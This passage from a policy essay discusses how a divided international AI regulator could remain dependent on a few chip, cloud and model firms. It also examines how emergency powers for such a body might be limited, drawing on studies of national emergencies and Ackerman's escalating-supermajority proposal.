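### Separate bodies that depend on the same firms

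Dividing a regulator's formal authority does not divide control over the supply of chips, computing power and expertise. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) criticises the UN for overlooking this. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that a few firms in a few countries controlled the main resources for AI. It also called for AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, which McNeil thinks would require investment from the same firms. A country might own its data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

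McNeil argues that the panel's proposed remedy, a Global AI Fund, could deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce if companies contributed computing power, models and training to it. A divided regulator would face the same danger. Nine council members might have separate votes and different political systems, but if all of them ran their hospitals and tax offices on one company's models, that company could pressure all nine at once.

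McNeil shows how countries could become dependent, but gives no example of a company using that dependence to change a government's vote. Refusing the companies' help could also leave a government without the computing power or trained staff to check what they tell it. A regulator could reduce the problem by using a compulsory levy to buy its own computing power from several suppliers, though this would be difficult while so few exist.

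### Emergency powers

The main objection to dividing authority is that divided bodies may act too slowly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists the slowness of diplomacy relative to AI development among the problems that any international AI institution would face. Suppose a dangerous model is on a badly protected server, and each day there is a 5 per cent chance that someone copies it. A council that takes 20 days to agree on a response has a 64 per cent chance of acting too late, compared with 5 per cent for a single official who can act after one day.

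The usual reply is to let one official act immediately, but only for a narrow purpose, for a short time and subject to review. Research on national governments suggests that these limits matter. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. This doesn't prove that emergency powers caused the decline. The crisis itself may have contributed, and leaders who already wanted more power may have been quicker to declare an emergency.

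In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied natural disasters, which governments cannot easily invent. Where constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, more people died in disasters of similar severity. Where it was easier to declare an emergency, human rights suffered more. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. The higher death tolls also cast doubt on the assumption that broader powers make a response more effective, though evidence from natural disasters may not apply to an AI model that can copy itself in seconds.

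Time limits fail if the person who holds the power can renew it. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 over the wall on the Mexican border.

Having another body approve renewals is better but not always enough. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, and in 2017 it made some of the emergency powers permanent. The emergency law didn't limit the powers to terrorism, and within weeks of the attacks the police had used them to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit.

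Both draft treaties to halt superintelligence improve on American law in one respect, because the Director-General's changes expire after 30 days unless the council approves them. But neither has a rule on whether the Director-General could then make the same change again. Thirty days is also long enough to do serious harm. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so a review after 30 days would have come too late. A court or council should be able to suspend an emergency order within a few days, and the order should last only as long as the council needs to reach a proper decision.

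In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. A simple majority of the legislature could approve them for a short time, but successive extensions would need 60, 70 and then 80 per cent of the votes. On the council of nine, the four thresholds would be five, six, seven and eight votes. If each member had an independent 20 per cent chance of being captured, the chance that captured members could force an order through would fall from 2 per cent at the first vote to 0.002 per cent at the fourth. But the chance that they could block it would rise from 2 to 56 per cent, so an order against a real and lasting danger would probably lapse. The regulator would therefore have to use the first few months to write ordinary rules.

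The regulator's power can also be narrow. An official might be able to pause a training run but not to seize the model, hand it to anyone else or grant exemptions. Someone who captured the regulator could still pause a competitor at a crucial moment. A charter could prevent this by making every pause apply to all models of similar capability, so that whoever controlled the regulator would have to stop their friends as well. This rule would have hindered anyone who wanted to single out Anthropic in June, but it would also make an honest official hesitate to stop one careless laboratory.
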